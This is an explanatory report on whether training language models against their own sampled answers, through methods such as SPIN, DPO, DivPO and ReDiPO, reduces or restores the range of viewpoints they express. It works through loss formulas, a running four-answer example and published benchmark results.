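# Does training a language model against its own typical answers reduce the range of viewpoints it expresses?

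## How a model is trained against its own answers, and what pluralism means

A large language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, it computes the probability of every possible next token given the prompt and the answer so far, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so sending the same prompt many times will produce some answers often and others hardly ever.

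Developers build a language model in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that follows "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy. The later stages, called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant. Some post-training methods only show the model good answers, while others also make some of the model's own answers less likely. This could remove valid but unusual answers or make room for them, depending on the training method and on what one means by a range of viewpoints.

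The example used throughout is a made-up question with four valid answers, A, B, C and D, which a model gives 60, 25, 10 and 5 percent of the time. A is the typical answer, meaning that the model gives it with high probability, so it recurs when someone repeats the prompt. D is a minority answer, meaning a valid answer that the model, or a human population, rarely gives. Each letter stands for a position that can be worded in many ways, so A's 60 percent is the total across all its phrasings. Because the shares add up to 100 percent, any share A loses must go to other answers, which may be D, B, or a fifth answer that is not valid.

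### Raising and lowering probabilities

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of example answers that developers have collected. It does so by minimizing this quantity, the loss:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{data}}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here x is a prompt, y an example answer, θ the model's adjustable numbers, and p_θ(y | x) the probability the model gives y after x. E is an average over the dataset. The loss is small when the example answers are probable and grows without limit as their probability approaches zero. It reaches its minimum when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data, as Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) note in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. If the dataset's answers to our question are A, B, C and D in the proportions 40, 30, 20 and 10, a perfectly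 trained model gives them in the same proportions, and D's share has doubled. If D is missing from the dataset, its probability falls only because the probabilities of other answers rise, since no term in the formula directly lowers the probability of a particular answer.

People can often say which of two answers is better more easily than they can write a good one, so much of post-training uses preference pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes a procedure in which the fine-tuned model produces two answers to a prompt and a human labeller picks the one they prefer. Developers can use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. They usually assume that the probability of a labeller preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' scores. In reinforcement learning, the language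 model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The part of the update that lowers an answer's probability is called the negative gradient.

A reward model gives each answer a single score, which doesn't record who disagreed. If seven labellers in ten prefer A to D, the model will score A higher, and by the same margin whether the other three were careless or belong to a community with different values. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that optimizing for averaged preferences can produce a model that suits no actual group.

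Reward-driven training can push a model toward answers that the reward model no longer scores accurately. The usual way to limit this is the KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving its answer probabilities away from those of a reference model, a frozen earlier copy. A setting called β controls the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues list among its purposes preserving diversity and preventing mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on one or a few answers when many are valid.

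In the best possible outcome under the penalty, each answer's probability is its reference probability times e raised to the power of its reward divided by β, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 100 percent. If all four answers earn the same reward, the shares stay at 60, 25, 10 and 5. If B earns one point more than the rest and β is 1, the shares become 42, 47.5, 7 and 3.5. With β at 0.1, B takes more than 99.9 percent. The same preference can thus leave the spread fairly intact or destroy it, depending on the β that the developers choose.

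The penalty is also asymmetric. Lambert explains that its most common form heavily penalizes putting probability where the reference model had little. In the example, removing D and sharing its 5 percent among the other answers in proportion gives a KL divergence of about 0.05, while swapping the probabilities of A and D gives about 1.37. The penalty therefore preserves the bulk of the reference model's distribution, including any narrowness it already had, but does little to preserve a rare answer.

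Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains directly on pairs, where y_w is the chosen answer and y_l the rejected one:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

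The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Each fraction compares an answer's current probability with its probability under the reference model, and the loss falls as the first fraction grows relative to the second. Each training step pushes the probability of y_w up and that of y_l down, and pushes harder on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

The loss depends only on the ratio between the two fractions. Suppose labellers chose B over A, and for simplicity each letter is a single text. Training might raise B from 25 to 50 percent and cut A from 60 to 30. Or B might fall from 25 to 20 while A falls from 60 to 12. In both cases B's fraction is four times A's, so the loss is the same. But the second outcome leaves 68 percent of the probability for C, D and everything else, and the formula doesn't determine how it is divided among them. According to Lambert,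 the probabilities of chosen and rejected answers often do fall together in practice. The lost probability may go to answers that were already the most likely, because negative gradients tend to move it there, which is called the squeezing effect.

Rejected answers can be on-policy, meaning sampled from the model being trained, or off-policy, meaning taken from another source or an older copy of the model. Lambert reports that the developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 used DPO with chosen answers from a large Qwen 3 model and rejected answers from a very small one, so the negatives were another model's typical answers. In this report, a self-generated negative is an output that developers sample from the model and then train it to make less likely.

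### Four ways to penalize a model's own outputs

Even with that restriction, training a model against its own answers covers four different practices, and whether valid minority answers survive depends on which one is used.

Developers can penalize every sample, regardless of its quality. They pair an answer drawn from the model with a target answer from a dataset, which training is meant to make more likely. Self-play fine-tuning, the method of Chen and colleagues, works this way. In the example, A serves as the negative about 60 times in 100 and D about 5 times, though nothing is wrong with either. How common D is after training then depends heavily on how often the target answers contain it.

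Developers can choose to penalize only wrong answers, as is common in mathematics and programming, where software can check a result. An update lowers the probability of answers that score below a baseline, such as the average score of the samples. If the checker accepts all four answers, they score the same, so the update doesn't lower D. But a checker that accepts only A would mark the other three valid answers, including D, as wrong. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal that separated the effect of the negative gradient from that of on-policy sampling. Sampling from the model's own answers accounted for how well the model retained earlier skills, and the negative gradient made no discernible difference. The experiments measured skills rather than viewpoints, so they settle little here, but they give some reason not to assume that lowering the probability of answers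 is destructive in itself.

A third practice penalizes answers for being common. The trainer draws 100 answers, finds that about 60 amount to A, and lowers A's score for that reason alone, while D, which appears about five times, is not penalized. This is the only one of the four practices that targets typicality. The others penalize A incidentally, because it turns up so often, or because somebody dislikes it. A penalty on frequency doesn't test quality, so it favours a rare mistake as much as a rare insight unless something else in the training filters the mistakes out.

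Finally, developers can penalize answers that raters or a reward model reject, as in DPO on pairs of answers that the model itself produced. A valid answer is then penalized if the rater or reward model prefers the other one. If the two answers in a pair are independent draws, about 57 pairs in 100 contain two different positions. D appears in about 10 pairs in 100, and in 6 of those it is paired with A. What happens to D therefore depends largely on a small number of comparisons with the typical answer. Training will make A less likely if raters find D refreshing, and will reduce D's share from its initial 5 percent if they find it odd.

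Real assistants are trained with several of these methods in sequence. Tülu 3, an open recipe that Lambert documents, starts with supervised fine-tuning, then uses preference pairs, some of which include the model's own answers, and ends with reinforcement learning on answers that software can check. Comparing a base model with the finished assistant therefore cannot show which penalty, if any, narrowed the range of answers.

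### Three meanings of pluralism

Whether a model has lost viewpoints also depends on what it was supposed to do with them. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things a pluralistic model might do, and later work has largely kept its terms. A contested question from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of this literature, illustrates the differences. The question is whether a city should expand car-free streets. Suppose half the residents want a broad expansion, 30 percent want an expansion with exemptions, and 20 percent want to keep current access.

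Overton pluralism means covering the reasonable views in one response, so an Overton-pluralistic model would lay out all three positions every time. The name comes from the "Overton window" in political science, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Someone has to judge which answers meet this standard, and judging badly produces false balance.

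Steerable pluralism means that a model adopts the view a user requests. For example, if a user asks for an answer that puts access for people with limited mobility first, the model should reason faithfully from that priority. A model that only changes its tone, or falls back on a stereotype of the group, does not meet this standard.

Distributional pluralism means expressing views in proportion to how many people in a population hold them. Over many samples, the model would argue for broad expansion half the time, for exemptions 30 percent of the time, and for current access 20 percent of the time. This suits a simulated opinion survey but works less well for other uses, since a harmful view that many people hold would appear often.

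A model can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. For example, a model that gives everyone the same balanced overview of the three positions satisfies Overton pluralism but fails distributional pluralism outright. Training that seems to reduce pluralism may therefore sometimes replace one kind with another, and a study that measures only one kind would not detect the change.

### Why a claim of pluralism must name a population

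The model that answers 60, 25, 10 and 5 percent may or may not underrepresent D, depending on how many people hold that view. If 5 percent do, the model matches them. If 20 percent do, it gives D a quarter of its proportional share. If hardly anyone does, it overrepresents D. We can't tell which case applies from the model's percentages alone, so a drop in D from 5 percent to 2 could be a loss or a correction.

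How well a model appears to match a population also depends on how finely the population is divided. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size and a question with two options. Four fifths of one group prefer the first option, and four fifths of the other prefer the second. A model that swaps the two groups' answers still reproduces the overall 50-50 split. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap at all, its error is 0 for the whole population and 0.6 for each group.

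For this reason the survey classifies tests by both the kind of pluralism and the human reference, which can be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. Wu and Bodhwani collected 70 works that were public by October 14, 2026. By the survey's criteria, only 29 of them named both a kind of pluralism and an empirically grounded group of people to measure it against. Some tested more than one combination, so there are 38 entries: 18 on distributional pluralism, 16 on steerable and 4 on Overton. All four Overton entries used a whole population as the reference, so no work that met the criteria had tested whether a model covers the views that members of a particular country or subgroup regard as defensible. This gap matters because the worry about losing minority viewpoints is largely about whether models cover such views.

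Comparing a model's answers with a population's is straightforward when a study names the population. Sorensen and colleagues put multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys to base models and their post-trained versions, then measured how far each model's distribution of answers was from that of people in the United States, Japan and Germany. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The distance from the American answers rose from 0.36 before post-training to 0.52 after it for Google's Gemma 7B, and from 0.37 to 0.53 for Meta's Llama 2 13B. These models are old, and the study measured the effect of post-training as a whole, so it bears on distributional pluralism but provides little evidence about self-generated negatives in particular.

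### Varied outputs and varied viewpoints

Most experiments measure something easier, namely output diversity: how much sampled answers to one prompt differ, whatever they differ in. Three measures are common.

Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible answers. It is the sum of each answer's probability times its logarithm, with the sign reversed. Shares of 60, 25, 10 and 5 percent give an entropy of 1.03 (with natural logarithms). A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that gives each of the four answers a quarter of the time scores 1.39.

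The effective number of distinct answers converts entropy into a count by raising e to the power of the entropy. In the example it is 2.8, so the model is about as varied as one choosing evenly among 2.8 answers. If the model gave A every time it now gives D, the number would fall to 2.4.

Researchers can measure how much answers differ by comparing their sentence embeddings, without sorting the answers into positions. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, and texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. Researchers sample a batch of answers, compute the distance between every pair of embeddings, and average the distances.

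None of these measures identifies a viewpoint. Entropy stays at 1.03 if A and D swap shares, even though the typical answer has become the rare one. Two essays in favour of car-free streets may have distant embeddings if one is a memoir and the other a budget analysis, while "the city should expand them" and "the city should not expand them" may have similar embeddings. Ten samples can differ in every sentence and all argue for A, and ten nearly identical samples can each set out all four positions. A change in output diversity is therefore at most indirect evidence of a matching change in the range of viewpoints.

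Wu and Bodhwani propose two more direct measures of Overton pluralism. Coverage is the share of human-supported views that the model expresses, and validity is the share of the model's views that have human support. A model that gives A, B, C and an invented position E equally often scores three quarters on both, but has the same entropy as a model that gives all four valid answers equally often. For distributional pluralism, they warn against relying on one overall figure, since a model can be close to a population on average and still give no probability to a view that a tenth of people hold. In our example, moving all of D's 5 percent to A produces an error of only 0.05 on the same scale from 0 to 1.

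Rare answers are also hard to observe. If the model gives answer D 5 percent of the time, a batch of ten samples has a 60 percent chance of containing no D, and a researcher needs 90 samples to be 99 percent sure of seeing it at least once. A study that draws ten answers per prompt before and after training can easily report that a minority answer was lost when the model still gives it, or miss a real loss.

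## The view that the penalty removes valid minority answers

The argument that the penalty removes valid minority answers is clearest for self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024. SPIN treats every sampled answer as a negative, whatever its quality, so if the dataset lacks a valid answer, training makes that answer less likely each time the model gives it. No single author defends the full argument, which combines the mathematics of SPIN with facts about the data that researchers have trained on.

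### How self-play fine-tuning works

Chen and colleagues take a model that has already gone through SFT and train it further on the same dataset. At the start of each round they freeze a copy of the model and have the copy write an answer y′ to every prompt x. The dataset supplies another answer, y. The model then trains on these pairs with the following loss:

$$L_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right],\qquad \ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$$

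Here the frozen copy p_t is the reference model, and λ is a positive setting with the same role as β in DPO. After each round, the trained model replaces the copy and generates new answers for the next round. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (Alami, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024) restates the procedure as DPO in which the preferred answer always comes from the dataset and the rejected answer from the previous version of the model.

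Chen and colleagues present this as a game in which the opponent, a frozen copy of the model, generates answers meant to pass for dataset answers, and the main player, the model in training, is trained to tell the two apart. Under a KL penalty that keeps the next opponent close to the last one, the best next opponent is the newly trained main player, so one model can fill both roles. Programs such as AlphaGo Zero also improved by playing earlier versions of themselves, but the rules of Go decide who has won, whereas in SPIN an answer loses only because it came from the model.

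In their main theorem, Chen and colleagues prove that this process stops only when the model matches the data, assuming the model is flexible enough to do so. If the frozen copy already gives answers with the same probabilities as the dataset, no change to the model can lower the loss. If the probabilities differ, the loss can still fall for a suitably chosen λ. They list as a limitation that the dataset therefore limits the model's performance. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review of training algorithms, likewise describes SPIN as a way to recover "a demonstration-level policy", meaning a model that answers at the level of its examples.

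The dataset also limits how often a model gives minority answers at the theorem's end point. If D makes up 2 percent of the dataset's answers, a model that gives it 5 percent of the time would fall to 2 percent. If the dataset contains no D, the model would never give it.

SPIN improved the model that Chen and colleagues tested, a version of Zephyr 7B. Over four rounds using 50,000 prompts, its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2. Another pass of SFT over the full dataset lowered the original score to 57.2, while DPO on about 62,000 preference pairs judged by GPT-4 raised it to 61.3. The benchmarks test arithmetic, common sense, general knowledge and popular falsehoods using answer keys, so a model could stop expressing any minority position on car-free streets and still get the same score.

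### A valid answer that the dataset lacks

SPIN uses one target answer per prompt, so the other positions are normally missing from that prompt's targets. Suppose the target for the car-free streets question takes position A. When the negative also takes position A, whatever the two texts have in common cancels out of the comparison. But when the negative takes a minority position such as D, which is never the target, nothing offsets the push against it. A model that gave minority answers to 5 percent of 50,000 prompts would supply about 2,500 of them as negatives in one round. Since the same parameters produce the answers to all prompts, a push on one question may also make minority answers rarer on related ones.

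A defender of SPIN can point out that SFT has the same optimum, so an answer missing from the training data would end up with zero probability under SFT too. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) treats poor diversity as one of SFT's main limitations.

The two methods do differ in the pressure they apply along the way. SFT presses on D only indirectly, and the pressure eases as D becomes rare. In SPIN the frozen copy supplies the negatives, so D keeps turning up at its old rate for the whole round, even if the model in training has almost stopped giving it. The push from each pair does weaken as the target pulls ahead, but slowly. With λ at 0.1, the push falls to a fifth of its starting strength only after the target has become about 3.5 billion times likelier relative to D than it was. (For a 200-token answer this is less remote than it sounds,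 because cutting each token's probability by slightly more than a tenth is enough.)

In practice, SFT stops short of its optimum, so the model keeps some of what it learned in pretraining, including answers that nobody put in the fine-tuning data. Chen and colleagues started from such a model, and their loss rewards removing anything that still distinguishes its answers from the dataset's. This removes some errors, but the loss has no term for validity, so it penalizes a sound position missing from the dataset in the same way as a false claim.

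### The targets came from a chatbot

A chatbot wrote the target answers that Chen and colleagues used, so they are wrong to call the targets human-annotated and to describe the goal as matching a distribution generated by humans. The targets come from Ultrachat200k, a subset of UltraChat. Ding and colleagues created UltraChat by connecting two instances of ChatGPT, as they explain in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (2023). They instructed one to imitate a human user and ask questions, and the other replied. Chen and colleagues themselves mention that OpenAI's models produced the roughly 1.4 million dialogues in UltraChat.

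In one example from the SPIN paper, the model was asked how commuters in Southampton usually travel. It at first gave exact percentages, which it had probably made up. The target answer opened with "I don't have access to current data" and then named buses, trains and taxis. After one round of SPIN, the model opened with a similar disclaimer and left out the figures. This improved the answer to this question, but the model also learned a stock chatbot phrase from another model.

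In these experiments, an answer "missing from the dataset" is roughly one that ChatGPT seldom gives, because each target is a single ChatGPT sample and is most likely to be a typical answer. If ChatGPT gave a position one time in a hundred, that position would be the target for about one comparable prompt in a hundred, whether 1 percent or 30 percent of people held it. This strengthens the erosion argument, because a valid answer can easily be one that ChatGPT rarely gives. However, the experiments are weaker evidence because they cannot show what SPIN would do with targets written by a broad group of people.

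### One ideal round overshoots

Even a dataset that contains all four answers does not guarantee steady progress towards its shares. Suppose the dataset gives A, B, C and D in the proportions 50, 30, 15 and 5, and treat each letter as a single text. Take any two answers, a and b. A pair with a as the target and b as the negative occurs with probability p_data(a) p_t(b), and the reverse pair with probability p_data(b) p_t(a). If z is the number inside ℓ when a is the target, the two kinds of pair together contribute

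$$p_{\text{data}}(a)\,p_t(b)\log(1+e^{-z})+p_{\text{data}}(b)\,p_t(a)\log(1+e^{z})$$

to the loss. This is smallest when

$$e^{z}=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(a)/p_t(a)}{p_{\text{data}}(b)/p_t(b)}$$

But z is λ times the logarithm of how much a has grown relative to b. Solving for the new probabilities gives the ideal result of one round, which Chen and colleagues prove as a theorem:

$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

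With λ at 1 the exponent is 1, and the model lands exactly on the dataset's shares. With λ at 0.1 the exponent is 10. The dataset contains C one and a half times as often as the model gives it, and 1.5 to the tenth power is about 58. The results, in percent, are:

| Answer | Model before | Dataset | After one ideal round, λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | 1 | 50 | 58 |
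| B | 25 | 30 | 21 | 30 | 26 |
| C | 10 | 15 | 77 | 15 | 11 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

At the smallest setting, A almost disappears, although it is the most common answer in the dataset. D started at exactly its dataset share but loses most of it because C's growth displaces it. B also falls, although the model was already giving it too rarely.

The formula also shows what would happen over several rounds. Each answer has a log ratio, which is the logarithm of the model's share divided by the dataset's share. One ideal round multiplies the difference between any two answers' log ratios by 1 − 1/λ. With λ at 0.1 the multiplier is −9, so every difference changes sign and grows ninefold. A second such round, with all its negatives drawn from the new model, would give A nearly 100 percent. The differences shrink over repeated rounds only if λ is above 0.5, so Chen and colleagues' inference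 from their formula that the process "naturally converges" to the dataset holds only for those values. Below 0.5, training would stop if the model reached the dataset's shares, but the rounds don't bring it closer to them.

Chen and colleagues set λ to 0.1 in the first three rounds and to 5.0 in the fourth, where the multiplier is a mild 0.8, because a larger value makes training more stable near the end. The calculation with 0.1 therefore applies to most of their training, but it does not predict what their model did, because an ideal round assumes unlimited training and a model that can set the probability of each answer freely. The real rounds made two passes over the data in very small steps, with one new sample per prompt. From the second round on, they also kept the previous round's negatives, which reduces the swing back. Their average scores rose smoothly to 60.8, 62.1, 63.0 and 63.2,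 which would be unlikely if the model were swinging from one answer to another. The overshoot describes the direction in which the loss pushes, and it means that the loss can push down a minority answer even when that answer appears in the dataset at the right rate.

### If the dataset contained the missing answers

One objection to this view is that the dataset is at fault, and in principle that is right. SPIN moves a model towards a dataset, and its loss does not penalize answers for being in the minority. If D makes up 20 percent of the targets but only 5 percent of the model's answers, the same formula raises D's share, and with λ at 1 it raises it to exactly 20 percent. Typical answers become less common at the same time because they supply most of the negatives.

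Some evidence for the reply comes from recommendation systems. *SPRec* (Gao et al., 2024) found that DPO made a language model recommend a few items too often. The paper's method alternated SFT with a DPO step that used items users had interacted with as targets and the model's own earlier predictions as negatives. Items that the model recommended too often therefore appeared often as negatives, which suppressed them. The method improved both accuracy and fairness. Recommended items are not viewpoints, but here self-generated negatives made the model's output less concentrated.

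Gao and colleagues had a log of what many users chose, which already contained varied targets in roughly the right proportions. A chatbot developer has no such log. For contested questions, somebody would have to collect the answers, decide which population they should represent, and spread the positions over repeated or similar prompts. Self-play appeals to developers largely because it needs fewer target answers. Liao, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that *IRIS*, a later variant of SPIN, achieved better benchmark scores with 26,000 target answers than SFT did with 200,000. A position that occurs once in 50,000 answers would have about four examples in the larger set and, more likely than not, none in the smaller one.

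Including a minority answer in the dataset may not preserve it, because the loss can fall while the target and the negative both become less likely, as with DPO. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *SPACE* that during SPIN's first round the dataset answers lost probability relative to the frozen copy, and the model's own answers lost it faster. Liao and colleagues saw the same pattern. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared absolute probabilities in the second round and found that the dataset answers were less likely than the model's own. In nearly half of the samples, the comparison with the frozen copy favoured the less likely answer.

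### Instability in later rounds

The same three papers report that SPIN becomes unreliable when it runs for longer. Wang, Sun and colleagues ran it for five rounds on Zephyr 7B, and the average over ten benchmarks peaked at 41.1 in the third round, then fell to 40.6. Scores on a single test can vary more. When Wang, Chen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems was 38 percent after the first round and 33, 40, 35 and 35 percent after the next four.

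Both groups blame the zigzagging scores on a vanishing signal. They argue that once the model's answer is identical to the dataset's, the two terms in the loss cancel and every possible model is equally good. This holds for a pair of identical texts, but not when the model merely gives answers at the same rates as the dataset. The two answers in a pair will then usually still differ, and any move away from the dataset's rates raises the average loss. The explanation therefore looks incomplete. Overshooting at a small λ is another possible cause, since it would also make scores zigzag, but benchmark scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

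The proposed remedies change the loss. SPACE replaces the difference between the two answers with separate terms, one that raises the probability of dataset answers and one that lowers the probability of generated answers. With this loss, dataset answers did gain probability in the experiments of Wang, Chen and colleagues. IRIS also separates the terms, and adds weights that favor the most informative answers early in training and even out as the model approaches the data. IRIS had the highest average in the comparison by Liao and colleagues, 44.6 against a best score of 41.2 for SPIN.

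T-SPIN, the method of Wang, Sun and colleagues, keeps the first model's answers and trains each new version to prefer its recent answers to those old ones. This comparison still provides a training signal when the recent answers resemble the dataset's. T-SPIN also replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards entropy, so its loss compares the probabilities of answers directly, without a frozen copy of the model. In the first round of the four-answer example, there are no older answers to compare with, and the derivation used for SPIN then makes each answer's new share proportional to its share in the dataset divided by its current share from the model. At the setting that Wang, Sun and colleagues used, the ideal result is about 18, 26, 33 and 22 percent. With the same targets and negatives, SPIN with λ at 0.1 leaves D with 1 percent instead of 22. How a penalty on the model's own answers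 affects a minority answer can thus depend heavily on the form of the loss.

None of these remedies preserves an answer that the dataset lacks, and a more stable method would remove it more reliably. SPACE and IRIS provably have the dataset's distribution as their optimum, which gives that answer a share of zero. In T-SPIN's first round, an answer with a share of zero in the dataset also gets a share of zero in the updated model.

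Researchers have observed collapse more directly in another kind of self-play, which uses no target answers. In self-play policy optimization (SPPO), the model writes several answers to a prompt, and a small preference model estimates how often each would beat the others. Training makes answers that win more than half the time more likely and the rest less likely. In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested SPPO on a toy problem in which the answers were points on a plane and every point in one region was equally good. The samples converged on a single point. When they added a penalty for moving away from a fixed, uniform reference, the samples stayed spread out.

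The effect was much milder in a real language model. Tang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from Mistral 7B and computed Self-BLEU, which is lower when the answers overlap less in wording. Without a KL penalty towards the original model, Self-BLEU rose only from 0.751 to 0.758 over three rounds. With the penalty, it fell to 0.691, and the model's answers also won more often against a competing model's. These figures concern wording rather than viewpoints. They also come from a method in which a judge picks the negatives, so they cannot confirm the argument from missing targets.

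RSPO keeps the same reference model throughout training, whereas SPIN replaces its frozen copy after every round. SPIN therefore limits how far the model moves in one round, but not how far it drifts from where it began. Alami and colleagues proposed a partial fix that draws the negatives from a mixture of earlier versions of the model.

Nobody appears to have measured minority viewpoints before and after SPIN. The evaluations in the SPIN, SPACE, T-SPIN and IRIS papers rely on benchmark scores, most of them for questions with a single correct answer. A direct test would need a dataset that contains several positions on contested questions in known proportions and deliberately omits some valid ones. Researchers could then train the same model with SFT and with SPIN and sample each version often enough to count the rare answers. If the erosion view is right, the omitted positions should become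 rarer under SPIN than under SFT, even when the two models match the rest of the dataset equally well.

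## The view that pushing down common answers makes room for rare ones

Self-play fine-tuning lowers the probability of common answers as a side effect. Researchers designed other methods to lower it, hoping that the freed probability would go to valid answers the model rarely gives.

Nobody has made this argument in full for minority viewpoints. The case for it combines experiments on chat replies, fiction, puzzles, molecules and images. Most of the methods add something to the penalty on common answers to keep the probability taken from them from going to nonsense, and how well that works varies a good deal.

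### Training against "I don't know"

The idea is older than today's assistants. In *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, He and Glass (2019) studied small neural networks that answered a large share of remarks with "I don't know" or something equally safe. They measured the problem by the max-ratio, the most frequent reply's share of all replies. On Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, the max-ratio was 37.4 percent for the model and 10.0 percent for the human speakers.

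During training, the model replied to each remark, and the trainer counted how often that exact reply had occurred in the last 200 batches. If its share exceeded a threshold, one update lowered the reply's probability and another raised the probability of what the human speaker had said. With the threshold at 1 percent, the max-ratio on Switchboard fell by 73.7 percent, to 9.8 percent. Ent-3, the entropy of the three-word sequences in the replies, rose by 149 percent, from 2.42 to 6.03, but was still below the 9.65 for human replies. Raters compared 300 samples and preferred the retrained model's reply in 36 percent and the original's in 18 percent, with ties in the rest.

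These figures describe replies to different remarks. The model always chose the most likely next word, so it would still have given the same answer each time it received the same prompt. Rarer replies were also not always relevant. To the remark "now these are long haired", the original model replied that it didn't know, while the retrained one replied that it had "been in a very very good shape".

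### Choosing the rare good answer

DPO normally trains on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers in a batch. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, kept the DPO loss and changed how the pairs are made. For each prompt, their method (DivPO) works as follows:

1. The model writes a pool of answers, and a reward model scores them.
2. A setting ρ marks off the top and bottom of the range of scores. Answers within ρ percent of the top are acceptable, and those within ρ percent of the bottom are poor.
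3. The most unusual acceptable answer becomes the chosen one.
4. The most common poor answer becomes the rejected one.

An answer can count as "unusual" because the model gives it a low probability, because its words are rare in the pool of answers, or because another language model labels it as different.

Suppose a pool of 20 answers contains 12 versions of A, five of B, two of C and one of D. The scores run from 3 to 9, and ρ is 30, so acceptable answers score at least 7.2 and poor ones at most 4.8. If D scores 7.5, DivPO chooses it even though some version of A scored 9. If D scores 6, it is neither chosen nor rejected. If D scores 3, ordinary DPO would use it as the negative, whereas DivPO would probably reject a badly written A instead. DivPO can therefore raise the probability of a rare answer and seldom lowers it directly. This is about as favourable to minority answers as a preference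 method gets, but the reward model must still rate D nearly as high as the best answer in the pool.

In the first experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and a job. More than one name in ten was Astrid. Every correctly formatted answer earned the same reward, so most of the negatives were valid answers that the model gave too often. Lanchantin and colleagues generated 10,000 people and divided the number of distinct names, cities and jobs by the number of valid outputs. The average across the three attributes was 24.1 percent for the original model, 8.5 percent after DPO on fresh samples, and 54.1 percent after DivPO. (The abstract gives the gain over DPO as 45.6 percent, but this is in percentage points. DivPO's figure is more than six times DPO's.) The reward model's average score for the outputs was the same as before training.

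In the second, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. With ρ at 30, DivPO produced 74.6 percent more distinct words than DPO, and its quality score was 6.4 percent lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and 11 of the lists included "witness". The same number of lists from the DivPO model contained 58 different words. When the original Llama expanded the lists into one-paragraph stories, DivPO's advantage in distinct words shrank to 15 percent, though word counts are a poor measure of how much the plots differed.

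### Bringing back answers from the base model

DivPO selects among answers that the assistant still gives. If post-training has made a valid answer so rare that it never turns up in the pool, no selection rule can choose it. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, address this by drawing 16 answers from the assistant and 16 from its base model. The assistant rewrites the base model's answers in its own style, because raw ones are often badly formatted or ignore the instruction. A judge model removes unsafe answers, and a reward model removes those that score well below the assistant's average. Each remaining answer r then gets a diversity score:

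$$D(r)=1-\max_{r'\neq r}\ \text{sim}(r,r')$$

Here sim is the similarity of two answers' embeddings, so an answer scores low if any other candidate closely resembles it. The method, ReDiPO, pairs answers of similar quality, labels the one with the higher diversity score as chosen, keeps the quarter of the pairs with the widest gap, and then runs ordinary DPO training on them. The rejected answers have passed the same checks as the chosen ones, so they are rejected mainly because they resemble other candidates.

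NoveltyBench, a test of open-ended requests, counts how many of ten sampled answers are distinct in substance. The results were:

| Model | Base model | Assistant | After DivPO | After ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

ReDiPO raised the count by 134, 33 and 44 percent. When asked to name a combat sport, the Llama assistant almost always said boxing before ReDiPO, and afterward it also named judo, wrestling and karate. When Samuel and colleagues paired the filtered OLMo answers at random instead of by diversity score, the count was only 5.76. Most of the gain therefore came from preferring the less redundant answer rather than from exposure to the base model's material. Of the language model experiments here, this one most clearly supports the idea that penalizing repetition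 makes room for other valid answers.

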